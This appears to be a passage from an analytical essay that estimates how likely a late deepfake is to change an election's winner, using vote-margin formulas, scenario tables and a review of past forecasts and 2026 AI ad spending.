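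When only two candidates go through to a second round, the gap between second and third place matters most. In France in 2002, the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, finished third with 16.2%, about 195,000 votes behind the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen, who had 16.9%. Polls had suggested a close second round between Jospin and President Jacques Chirac, who instead faced Le Pen and won with 82%.

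Many parliaments admit only parties that win a minimum share of the vote, often 5%. In Germany's 2025 election the left-wing party BSW won 4.98%, about 9,500 votes short. If it had reached 5%, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats would not have had the majority they used to form a government.

The formula needs a small change for a low minimum share such as 5%. Clearing the minimum depends on the party's own total, so a supporter who switches to another party hurts it about as much as one who abstains, and the factor of two in front of s disappears. Fewer votes are also at stake. If BSW had finished just above 5% instead, losing four in every thousand of its voters would have kept it out of parliament. A fake that reached 40% of its supporters before they voted would have needed to turn only 1% of those people away from the party.

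Referendums have a single threshold, usually 50%, and some are very close. Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by 54,288 votes, or 1.2 points. Moldova's October 2024 referendum on adding the goal of joining the European Union to its constitution passed by about 10,500 votes, or 0.7 points. Field experiments on ballot measures suggest that late persuasion also moves more votes in referendums than in general elections. Where a referendum also needs a minimum turnout, a fake can defeat it just by discouraging people from voting.

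### Estimating the lead without the fake

All these margins are final results, so they already include the effect of any fake that reached voters. A forecaster has to estimate the lead the target would have had without the fake (L).

Past results are one guide, but they have to be adjusted for the national swing. Finstad won by 17 points in 2024 and narrowly lost in 2026, but the national House vote also moved about 17 points toward the Democrats, so a district that simply followed the country would have ended up almost tied. A late event isn't needed to explain the drop. The comparison can't rule out a small effect, though, because individual districts usually depart from the national swing by several points, and a tenth of a point decided this race.

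Results for other offices in the same district on the same day give another baseline, since they reflect the same turnout and national mood. This baseline is also flawed, because a candidate's personal appeal can look like the effect of a fake. Johnson told MPR News that some of his supporters may not have voted for a Democrat for any other office. A late fake that hurt Finstad would have produced much the same result.

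## An estimate of the chance of a changed outcome

After the 2016 American presidential election, several commentators argued that false stories on Facebook had won Donald Trump the election. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) estimated that for this to be true, one fake story would have needed the same persuasive effect as 36 television campaign ads.

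### Thirty-six television ads

The two economists first noted that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if Trump's margin in every state had been smaller by 0.51% of the voting-age population.

Next they estimated how many false stories people saw. They collected 156 stories from the three months before the vote, using two fact-checking sites and a list from BuzzFeed. Facebook users had shared the ones that favored Trump 30.3 million times and the ones that favored Clinton 7.6 million times. To estimate readership from shares, they asked 1,208 adults three weeks after the election whether they remembered particular headlines. About 15.3% remembered the average fake headline, but 14.1% remembered headlines that the researchers had made up for the survey. They took the difference, 1.2%, as the share of adults who saw and remembered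 the average story.

Facebook users had shared that average story 386,000 times, which gives about 0.03 remembered stories per adult for every million shares. At that rate, the average adult saw and remembered 0.92 stories that favored Trump and 0.23 that favored Clinton, a net 0.69 in Trump's favor.

The last step was to find the persuasion rate f, the share of people not already voting for Trump whom each net story would have had to win over. Trump's margin grows by about

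(N + 2C) × x × f

where x is the 0.69 stories, C is the share of adults who voted for Clinton (26.6%) and N is the share who chose neither candidate, mostly by staying at home (48%). C counts twice for the same reason that s does in the formula for D. The bracket comes to almost exactly 1, so f has to be about 0.51% divided by 0.69, or 0.73%. Research on the 2004 and 2008 elections suggested that one television ad persuades about 0.02% of the people who see it, and 0.73% is about 36 times as much.

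The comparison with ads makes the required effect sound larger than it was, because ads persuade so few people. A rate of 0.73% means persuading one person in 137, about three times the switching rate that Kalla and Broockman's field experiments imply for late campaign contact. Allcott and Gentzkow also mention two studies that found ads 10 and 40 times as persuasive, which would reduce the 36 ads to about four, or to fewer than one. They had reason to set these aside, since one had a weaker design and the other measured stated voting intentions within a week of seeing the ad. Under their own alternative assumptions, the answer ranged from 13 ads, if every share led 20 people to see a story, to 66, if Clinton's supporters saw far fewer pro-Trump stories than other people did.

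In another way the hurdle was much higher than 36 ads suggests, because that figure is how persuasive each of the 156 stories would have had to be with their effects added together. A single story is the closer precedent for one late fake. By the same method, a story seen by 1.2% of adults would have had to win over about 42% of the Clinton voters and non-voters who saw it.

Allcott and Gentzkow dropped the 36-ad figure when they revised the paper in April 2017, and took no position on whether fake news had decided the election. They wrote only that if a false story was about as persuasive as an ad, the stories in their database had changed vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. A very surprising story, such as the false report that the Pope had endorsed Trump, might do more than an ad. Gentzkow also noted, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, that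 a voter can come to dislike a candidate because of a story and then forget the story. The survey would not have detected that kind of influence.

### Four sizes of fake

Allcott and Gentzkow started with the election result and calculated how much persuasion it would have required. The formula D = (1 − e) × r × t × (2s + a) instead estimates the margin shift from what is known about late fakes. The table applies it to three scenarios and to the running example.

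| Input | Low | Middle | Earlier example | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already voted (e) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reach (r) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Target's supporters among those reached (t) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch to the rival (s) | 0.25% | 0.5% | 2% | 3% |
| Abstain or choose a minor candidate (a) | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Margin shift (D) | 0.003 points | 0.04 points | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |
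| Votes moved in a contest of one million | About 30 | About 430 | 6,000 | 20,000 |

The 43% share of votes already cast is the American figure for two days before the 2026 midterms. The low reach of 2% is about the upper bound for the fake Irish news bulletin and close to the 1.2% that Allcott and Gentzkow found for the average false story. The middle reach of 10% is a guess that allows for private messages and word of mouth, which view counts miss. The rates for switching and abstaining come from the field experiments and the estimates for the Comey letter, a real event that serves as an upper guide.

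On this evidence, the fake in the earlier example is severe. Its reach is twice the highest known for any late AI fake, and its rates are four times the middle rates. The middle fake would have moved about 140 votes in Minnesota's 1st district, where the Democrat won by 317 votes in 2026.

The high scenario requires a country with almost no early voting, a recording that half the voters hear, and a reaction as strong as the largest poll-based estimates for the Comey letter. In a worse but conceivable case, a fake would reach 60% of voters, and they would react as Montana's election-day voters did to the news of a real assault. D would then be 4.2 points, though nobody has documented a fake that came close to this.

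Experiments on video neither confirm nor rule out the high rates. The study with homemade deepfakes used fakes of two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the better-made video reduced people's desire to vote for Harris by 23% and an audio version reduced it by 31%, but the fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. (The study itself, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, gives 20% as the largest fall.) If real exposure has a fifth of the effect of exposure in a survey, as the chatbot experiment suggested, Harris would lose about 5% or 6% of his supporters, close to the 5% in the high scenario, and McDonald would lose none. A forger could not have known beforehand which result to expect.

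### From a shift to a probability

A fake that cuts the target's lead by D points changes the winner only if the target would otherwise have won by less than D. Suppose forecasters know only that the lead without the fake would be between −10 and +10 points, with every value equally likely. The fake can overturn leads between 0 and D, which cover D of those 20 points, so the chance of a changed winner is D/20. If the range is −3 to +3 instead, the chance is D/6.

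| Scenario | Lead between −10 and +10 | Lead between −3 and +3 | House race chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| Middle | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| Earlier example | 3% | 10% | 0.6% |
| High | 10% | 33% | 1.9% |

The last column uses actual results. Only 9.4% of House races in 2018, 2022 and 2024 finished within 5 points, or a little under 2% of races for each point of margin. NBC Miami reported a similar share, about 10%, for 2024 alone. If forgers pick sides at random, the target would have won half of these races without the fake, so the chance of a changed outcome is about 0.94% per point of D. If leads were instead spread evenly from −10 to +10, half of all races would finish within 5 points, so assuming an even spread overstates the risk to an ordinary House race about fivefold.

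The even spread is a much better fit for a race that the polls show as close. State polls in 2020 missed the margin by 5.1 points on average. If errors of that size follow a bell curve and the polls show a tie, each point of D adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of a changed winner, compared with 5 under the even spread. No one can be sure before a vote that the lead is within 3 points, so the second column describes what a forger might achieve by happening to choose only races that close. Polls were unusually poor in 2020, and a country with better ones would fall somewhere between the first two columns.

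An overall forecast needs a weight for each scenario, and the weights are a matter of judgement. Suppose a late fake about a candidate in a close race has a 45% chance of a low effect, 45% of a middle one, 8% of one the size of the earlier example and 2% of a high one. The chance that it changes the winner is then about 0.5%. Four-fifths of that comes from the two largest effects, although their combined weight is only 10%. Raising the weight of the high scenario to 10%, at the expense of the low one, would increase the estimate to 1.3%. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how often a fake has a much larger effect than usual.

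### Which input matters most

Because the terms multiply, raising reach by a tenth has the same effect as raising both rates by a tenth. But some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table starts from the middle scenario, where D is 0.04 points, and varies one input at a time across its plausible range.

| Input | Range | Smallest D | Largest D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already voted (e) | 0.68 to 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3 |
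| Supporters among those reached (t) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Switching and abstaining (s and a) | Low to high values | 0.01 | 0.23 | 16 |
| Reach (r) | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 25 |

Reach is the most uncertain input, followed by switching and abstaining. Early voting matters less than either, and a forecaster can determine it from the number of ballots already in, which officials publish. The closeness of the race doesn't affect D, but it affects the probability about as much as the two rates do. The same fake is about 18 times as likely to change the winner in a race known to be within 3 points as in a House race picked at random.

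Changing any single input does not raise the middle fake's effect above a quarter of a point. Wide sharing without strong persuasion, or the reverse, has little effect. When reach and both rates are all at their highest values, D is 1.1 points, even where 43% of people have already voted.

It would be worth finding out how many voters heard the Slovak recording before they voted, since that would narrow the forecast a good deal. Another experiment on whether people can spot a deepfake would hardly help, because a fake can damage a politician without being believed.

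### Thirty fakes

A small chance repeated often enough becomes a large one. If each of n fakes has a chance p of changing its contest, and the contests are independent, the chance that at least one winner changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fake the size of the earlier example has a 3% chance of changing the outcome of a race with a lead anywhere from −10 to +10. With one such fake in each of thirty races, the chance that at least one outcome changes is 60%. With thirty middle-size fakes, the chance is 6%, and it would take about 320 of them to reach 50%.

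The thirty fakes are not fully independent, because some of the uncertainty is common to all of them. If American voters turn out to be very hard to sway in the last two days, that will be true in every district. Applying the weights above to whole batches of fakes, with all thirty the same size, gives a chance of about 10% that at least one winner changes. Treating each fake's size as a separate draw gives 15%. Either way, a changed result somewhere in a large country is much more likely than in any particular race, and it could easily be for an office that few people outside the district have heard of.

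Changing control of a legislature is much harder because several results have to change in the same party's favor in the same election. Inside Elections calculated that three seats decided control of the House in 2024, and that Republicans won them by 7,309 votes combined, or 0.005% of all House votes. A fake that shifted the margin by 0.6 points in each of those districts would have flipped only Iowa's 1st, because the Republican margins in the other two were about 0.7 and 1 point.

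If thirty fakes all target the same party and each has a 3% chance of changing a seat, there is a 60% chance that at least one seat changes but only a 6% chance that three or more do. At the middle size, the chance of three or more is about one in 26,000. Three changed seats would decide control only if the chamber were within three seats of changing hands. Democrats could have lost thirty of the seats counted in ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) and still controlled the House.

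Fakes made for opposite sides would also work against each other. According to Ellis, Republicans won six and Democrats five of the 11 House races decided by less than two points in 2024. If both parties' supporters released fakes in all of them, some seats might change hands in each direction with little effect on either party's total.

A single fabrication about a party leader or a presidential candidate avoids much of this difficulty, but it needs to have a larger effect. Only the high scenario reaches the shift of about one point that would have changed control of the House in 2024, or the 1.7 points that would have changed the presidential result.

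### What the estimate may get wrong

A fake can rally the target's supporters. In the formula, two supporters who vote out of anger and would otherwise have stayed at home offset one who switches to the rival. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes James Talarico, who won, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so his victory is poor evidence either that the fakes helped him or that they did him no harm.

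Backlash can also change the outcome, by electing a target who would have narrowly lost. The probability that somebody different wins therefore depends only on the size of the shift. Forecasters who care whether a forger gets the intended result should lower their estimate to account for backlash, but those who care whether a fabrication changes the winner should not.

A stronger objection seems to be that news coverage can multiply a fake's reach. With middle rates and 43% of votes already cast, a fake that 5% of remaining voters see or hear directly moves the gap by 0.02 points. Suppose television reports reach another 45%. If those viewers react as strongly as the first group, D rises tenfold, to 0.21 points. If they react a tenth as strongly because the reporter has told them the recording is false, D only about doubles.

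Experiments suggest that a forgery still affects people who know it is fake, though less. In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an online experiment with 802 people, a deepfake lowered opinions of a politician although participants found it hard to believe. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested invented scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people and found that videos substantially damaged reputations while written versions did not. If that difference holds outside the laboratory, a newspaper that describes a fake in words does less harm than a broadcaster that plays the clip. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage in Dan's study, but the fact-check in the Pelosi and Buma experiment did not repair ratings, so it is still unclear how much a quick correction helps.

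Coverage is damaging when it treats the fake as genuine, as the *Daily Mail* did with the Zinoviev letter. A modern newsroom would probably check an anonymous recording first, but a talk-show host or a well-known politician may not, which is the main reason to keep 50% as the upper value for reach.

Attackers may also misjudge which races are close. With polling errors as large as those of 2020, each point of D adds 6 percentage points to the chance of a changed winner if the polls show a tie, 4.6 if they show the target ahead by 5 points, and 1.8 if they show the target ahead by 10. A forger who picks a race with a five-point gap therefore loses only about a quarter of the chance they would have in a tied race. A forger who picks a lopsided race loses nearly all of it. Several have picked such races, including those behind the New Hampshire robocall and the Irish bulletin, whose targets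 won by 44 and 34 points. If half of all late fakes are aimed at races like those, the estimate of one in 200 falls to one in 400.

The formula also doesn't cover fakes that work without persuading voters. A fake that drives a candidate out of the race, as Muharrem İnce said had happened to him in Turkey, only has to affect that candidate. Its chance of success depends on the candidate's nerve and private life, and there are no usable statistics on either.

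A court might also annul the vote. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election two days before the second round, citing a covert online campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had come first in the first round. The authorities barred him from the 2025 rerun, which another candidate won. Deepfakes of his rivals were not the issue, and the court did not need to estimate how many votes the campaign had moved. But the case shows that the official response to interference can change who takes office even if the interference itself would not have. The possibility of annulment also gives a losing side a reason to exaggerate the effect of a fake, and perhaps to release one against itself.

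Annulments for false statements about a candidate are rare. In 2010 a British election court voided Phil Woolas's 103-vote victory because he had made false claims about a rival in his leaflets. The law concerns the conduct of candidates and their agents, so it would be harder to apply to an anonymous forger. Removal and annulment raise the one-in-200 estimate, but there are too few known cases to say by how much.

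### When a late fake could decide an election

A half-point lead is a useful test because a little under 1% of House races, and a larger share of Senate races, finish that close. The table shows what share of the remaining voters a fake would have to reach to overturn such a lead, if half of those voters supported the target.

| Rates of switching and abstaining | Nobody has voted | 43% have voted |
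|---|---|---|
| Middle | 67% | Impossible |
| Earlier example | 17% | 29% |
| High | 13% | 22% |

A late fabrication could plausibly decide an election if most of these conditions hold:

1. The target would otherwise win by less than about half a point, or clear a legal threshold by a similarly small amount.
2. Most people have yet to vote when the fake appears, as in countries where nearly everyone votes on one day.
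3. At least a fifth of them meet it before voting. In a large electorate this takes paid calls or advertisements, a broadcaster, or a politician with a following. In a state legislative district or a small town, a few local groups may be enough, and *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* warns that believable fakes may have more influence within tightly connected communities.
4. Those who meet it include many of the target's own supporters, and their loyalty is weak. Primaries, referendums and contests between little-known candidates fit this better than a general election between two established parties.
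5. The accusation is believable about that particular person, and the target cannot disprove it in time, as with an invented private conversation.

A fake that works by persuasion needs the first condition. Strength in the others can loosen that condition but not remove it, and in the high scenario the limit rises to 2 points. A false report that the target has withdrawn doesn't need the fourth condition or the first half of the fifth, because loyal supporters can act on it too, but it has to spread faster than the denial.

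Slovakia in 2023 met the second condition and perhaps the third, and Slovaks' distrust of their institutions helped with the fifth. But the target's party lost by 5 points, more than twice the shift in the high scenario. The New Hampshire robocall, which had paid distribution, nearly met the third condition, but the primary was never close. Minnesota's 1st district met the first condition in 2026, but the forgers whose work became known that autumn targeted Senate races.

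## How past forecasts of deepfake disruption held up

Future elections could disprove the forecast that a late fake in a close race has about a one-in-200 chance of changing the winner. Most warnings about deepfakes since 2018 are harder to check, because few included a number or a date.

### What makes a forecast scoreable

Nobody can score a forecast unless it names an event, a deadline and a test for whether the event happened. "Deepfakes will disrupt democracy" names none of these. People who disagree about the danger could still agree on whether a forecast with all three came true, such as "By the end of 2018, a deepfake of a political candidate will pass two million views before anyone debunks it."

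If the forecaster also gives a probability, the Brier score measures its error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The score is less informative about rare events. If a fake decided a national election once in fifty years, someone who forecast 0% every year would probably have a perfect record for decades, then a terrible score in the year it happened.

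Claims about deepfakes and elections differ in how far anyone can check them.

| Type of claim | Example | Can it turn out wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Has an event, a deadline and a test | The 2018 wager on two million views | Yes |
| Lacks a deadline or a test | Chesney and Citron's warning that a well-timed fake could tip an election | No, because there is always a later election |
| Predicts a harm other than a changed winner | Voters will stop trusting real recordings | Only if someone chooses a measure of trust beforehand |

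### The 2018 wager and the 2020 warnings

In June 2018, *IEEE Spectrum* reported that AI researchers were betting on whether, by the end of the year, a deepfake video about a political candidate would pass two million views before anyone debunked it. According to Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), which reposted part of the article, those betting yes would win Manhattans and those betting no would win tiki drinks. Tim Hwang, who directed a program on the ethics of AI at Harvard and MIT, thought the motive for making such a video was obvious and wondered why nobody had seen one yet.

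Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake video would disrupt a political campaign somewhere in the world, according to a WIRED account that Political Wire (2018) quoted days before the midterms. No known video met the terms of the bet. Gary Grossman's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the midterms.

The Metaculus question *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* covered a narrower version of the bet. On the site, which collects probability forecasts from the public, 81 people gave a combined 20% chance that such a video would pass two million views. The answer was no, so their Brier score was 0.04 (lower is better). An even bet on yes makes sense only if the bettor puts the chance above 50%, a forecast that would have scored worse than 0.25, though people betting cocktails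 may not calculate that carefully.

The two-million-view threshold measures reach. A video could have met it without changing any votes, and a fake with fewer views could have decided a small election.

Other early predictions were looser. The British innovation foundation Nesta predicted that deepfakes would become weapons in 2019, without saying how to judge whether this had happened. That January, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup a week after the release of a video of the president that some of his opponents called a deepfake. Nobody has shown that it was one, so whether the prediction came true depends on whether a suspected deepfake counts.

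Warnings about the 2020 American election began more than two years before the vote, as in The Next Web's *Experts warn DeepFakes could influence 2020 US election* (2018). The World Economic Forum's *Deepfake democracy* (2020), published weeks before the vote, suggested that forgers could subtly alter a genuine speech to make viewers doubt the candidate's mental health. Because these warnings are nearly always phrased with "could," no outcome can prove them wrong.

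Two writers imagined a late deepfake in detail, and both set it on 2 November 2020, the day before the vote. In *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election*, Thor Benson described a fake video of the Democratic candidate that went viral at two in the afternoon and won Donald Trump re-election. In BBC Science Focus' *Deepfakes*, a fake recording about Russia targeted Trump, who then lost. Benson made clear that his scenario was a possibility, not a prediction.

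The fake in Benson's story would have come too late to influence most votes. About 100 million of the 158 million people who voted in 2020 did so before election day, leaving only a little over a third of the votes. Suppose the fake had reached half of the remaining voters, and half of those had planned to vote for Joe Biden. Trump needed to gain 0.6 points in each of three states to force a tie, which would have required these Biden supporters to switch or stay at home at more than four times the middle rates in the earlier estimate. The required rates would have been higher still in practice, because Democrats voted early more than Republicans did that year, so fewer of the remaining voters supported Biden.

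Nothing like either story happened. Tim Hwang, who had wondered in 2018 where the deepfakes were, wrote with Clint Watts in *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare* (2020) that deepfakes still weren't playing a major role. The manipulated videos of the 2020 campaign were ordinary edits. One, shared by a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, distorted Biden's views on police funding, and another made him appear to fall asleep during an interview. NPR's *Where are the deepfakes in this presidential election?* (2020) gave the most likely reason, which is that simple deceptions worked well enough without the technology.

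### Armageddon in 2024

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 revived the warnings, and about half the world's population could vote in a national election in 2023 or 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects some of the predictions, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon" in which "elections get screwed up". In August 2023, political experts at the University of Virginia warned that operatives might release deepfake ads at the last minute to turn an election (McKenzie, *Is That Real?*, 2023).

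In April 2024, Hetzner (2024) reported that the political consultants Julius van de Laar and Craig Oliver feared deepfake disruption, and noted that about 44,000 votes in three states had separated Biden from a tie in 2020. Adding the margins of several states together makes an election look easier to tip than it is, and the margins in the deciding states turned out to be wider in 2024 than in 2020.

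Other well-known figures from this period measure worry, and someone can be extremely concerned about an event they think has a 1% chance of happening. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years, and said that AI was amplifying it. The ranking is based on how serious people in politics, business and other fields think various risks are. It names no event, so it can't be checked now that the two years are over. Simon and Altay also cite a survey in eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to make fake content, and a survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

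Forecasting websites did better because their questions must eventually be answered. The table lists the three Metaculus questions on deepfakes for which the final forecast and result are known.

| Question | Forecasters | Final forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a deepfake of a 2018 US candidate pass two million views? | 81 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Will a deepfake that does real damage make a major front page in 2023? | 211 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
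| Will a politician in a G20 country blame a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025? | 187 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

The last score overstates the crowd's accuracy, because people could change their forecasts until the question closed on 31 December 2024, when few losing candidates were left who might make the claim. Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) also has a score averaged over the question's whole life, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The crowd scored −51.7, about the same as a constant forecast of 65%, which has a Brier score of 0.42. So for much of the nineteen months the question was open, the crowd thought a prominent loser would probably blame a deepfake, and nobody did. The question opened twelve days after Muharrem İnce withdrew from the Turkish presidential race and said the material about him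 was fake, which may have made such a claim seem likely.

People alarmed about deepfakes clearly got only one forecast right, and it concerned a different harm. In Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), forecasters expected a damaging deepfake to make front-page news within a year, and one did. Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), which covered covert influence campaigns in the 2024 presidential election, closed at 66%.

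Only one question came close to addressing whether AI changed who won an election. Manifold's *Will there be evidence by the end of 2024*, a play-money market with only nine traders, stood at 21% shortly before it closed. A yes resolution required a credible study showing that AI had altered an election's outcome, and confirmation from election authorities or independent observers, all by 31 December 2024. Traders pointed out that such studies take months or a year, so an autumn election was unlikely to qualify even if AI had changed its result.

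The closest thing to official confirmation came from Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election in December 2024 and listed the opaque use of AI in the campaign among its reasons. Someone scoring forecasts leniently might have accepted that as confirmation, while a stricter scorer would have objected that the court never showed that AI had changed any votes. The same 21% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 under the strict reading and 0.62 under the lenient one.

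Other markets had similar trouble. Manifold's *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, which covered the American campaign, stood at 26% before the vote. To count, a deepfake had to be aimed at influencing the election, reach at least 100,000 voters, and still be widely believed after journalists debunked it. The video falsely accusing Tim Walz, which drew millions of views in October 2024, might have qualified, depending on whether it was made with AI and how many people had to keep believing it. A market on whether one side would use fabricated audio against its opponent resolved No only after one Manifold user asked for counterexamples and others offered the New Hampshire robocall, which no candidate had made.

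### The case for calm

Some researchers had expected little disruption. In 2023 the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were exaggerated. Simon and Altay repeated the claim with Keegan McBride in *AI’s impact on elections is being overblown* (2024), eight weeks before the American vote. In the version that Government Technology reprinted, they argued that mass persuasion is hard, that people who learn something new rarely change their behavior much, and that many other things affect a national election.

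Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, had also predicted that powerful free language models would not cause a flood of misinformation, because the difficult part had always been distributing it rather than making it. To check this after the election, they audited every case in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reports the results.

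Kapoor and Narayanan first sorted the cases by intent. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78, or 39 of 74 excluding financial scams. Of 22 uses in campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the campaign's own material. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government.

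Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for instance by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Among false claims about the American election, the News Literacy Project counted seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, as AI-made fakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. An Indian video made the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his rival's victory by cutting out the word "not".

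The cost estimate shows that these fakes did not require AI, but it does not show that they were harmless. A voice actor's imitation of a candidate, released just before the vote, could decide a close race just as well. AI also saves time and avoids the witness that hiring an actor creates. A forger who wants to release something two days before the vote may not have time to hire an actor, or may be afraid to involve one. The New Hampshire audio cost $1 and took twenty minutes to make, and the speed matters more than the low cost.

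The audit is most useful for its argument about demand. Kapoor and Narayanan say that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and are least inclined to doubt it. This means a low t in the margin-shift formula, where t is the share of people reached who would have backed the target. They think the argument fits best where voters are polarised and both sides can already reach everyone, which describes an American presidential election better than a mayoral race or a referendum.

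Their sample has gaps, as they admit. Seventy-eight cases is surprisingly few for a year with so many elections, so the database may have missed many. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, listed 133. Both include only fakes that somebody noticed and reported.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay reviewed research on persuasion, on how people find information and on how the 2024 campaigns used AI, and concluded that AI's influence on results had been overestimated. One study they cite removed all political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and found no effect on turnout, knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Another showed eight months of ads to two million persuadable voters and found small differences in turnout. Simon and Altay also argue that politicians' lies did more damage in 2024 than anything AI produced.

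This evidence is strong on routine advertising but weaker on late fakes, which tell voters something new. The review shows why the predicted mass persuasion didn't happen, but it is much less informative about whether one recording, released in the right place, could shift the vote by half a point.

The technology companies' reports support the sceptics' view, though the companies had an interest in playing down the problem. Meta's figure for AI-generated content, less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation, is consistent with the audit. OpenAI said in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than twenty deceptive operations that year and that none had used its models to build a viral audience. Neither company could see what circulated on other platforms.

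Digital forensics specialist Hany Farid gave a more mixed verdict in NPR's (2024) review of the year, describing a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" that led people to give up. A candidate can't attribute a defeat to that pollution, and none of the forecasting questions measured it.

### $187 million of AI ads

By 2026, American warnings were about more visible deepfakes. In April, The American Prospect (2026) described politics as inundated with them. In June, Axios published *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), and the same week the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) predicted that the midterms would be the first election in which deepfakes played a significant role. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen was more cautious, telling PolitiFact that AI content would certainly play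 a bigger role than in 2024 but that its impact remained to be seen.

Shelley's prediction about volume came true by a wide margin. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted the ads that campaigns and their allies had made or altered with AI.

| Date of count or report in 2026 | AI ads found | Spent on showing them | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | – | 48% carried a disclaimer |
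| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | – |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | Over 70% had none |
| 12 November | – | $187 million | – |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and the September figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), and the share without a disclaimer from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The final figure comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which puts it at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

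The counts are probably too low, because the researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI images in advertising they already monitored. They would miss a realistic ad that nobody labeled or reported, so the true share without a disclaimer is probably above 70%. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Michael Franz and Travis Ridout, who work on the project, blame the missing disclaimers on a patchwork of state laws. Even so, $187 million is under 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for all political advertising in the cycle.

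James Talarico, the target of the false assault accusation in Texas, was a frequent subject of deepfakes. In an ad by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, a computer-altered Talarico read aloud real social media posts he had written years earlier, adding asides he never made, such as "So true" (The Express Tribune, 2026). The ad was labeled "AI-generated" in small type in the lower right corner. Farid told KEYT that he missed the label on first viewing. He thought it fair to call the ad deceptive even if every post was genuine, because seeing a candidate say something has a different effect from reading it.

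A group aligned with President Trump, Citizens for Sanity, went further and showed Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things". Few viewers probably mistook it for a real recording. Both ads appeared months before the vote, well before the final 30 days in which Texas bans deceptive deepfakes, so neither is a late fabrication. They are still the largest test so far of whether fabricated footage of a candidate wins votes.

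Talarico made the Republican ads part of his own campaign. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes one spot in which Talarico walks through a warehouse full of televisions showing the ads and denies their claims. Another carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". Talarico beat the Republican, Ken Paxton.

The headline of Javaid's NPR report after the election concluded that AI ads hadn't swayed voters. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology and had much left to try. The strategists had a motive to say this, since they had just spent most of the money, but it could also be true. Before the vote, Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, had called the ads' effect on turnout unclear, and the election result alone did not settle the question.

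### What one lopsided election can show

Democrats won the national House vote by 14 points in a year when Republicans bought nine-tenths of the AI ads. That rules out an enormous effect, because if such ads could shift the vote by ten points wherever they ran, some Republicans in well-funded races should have done noticeably better than the national trend.

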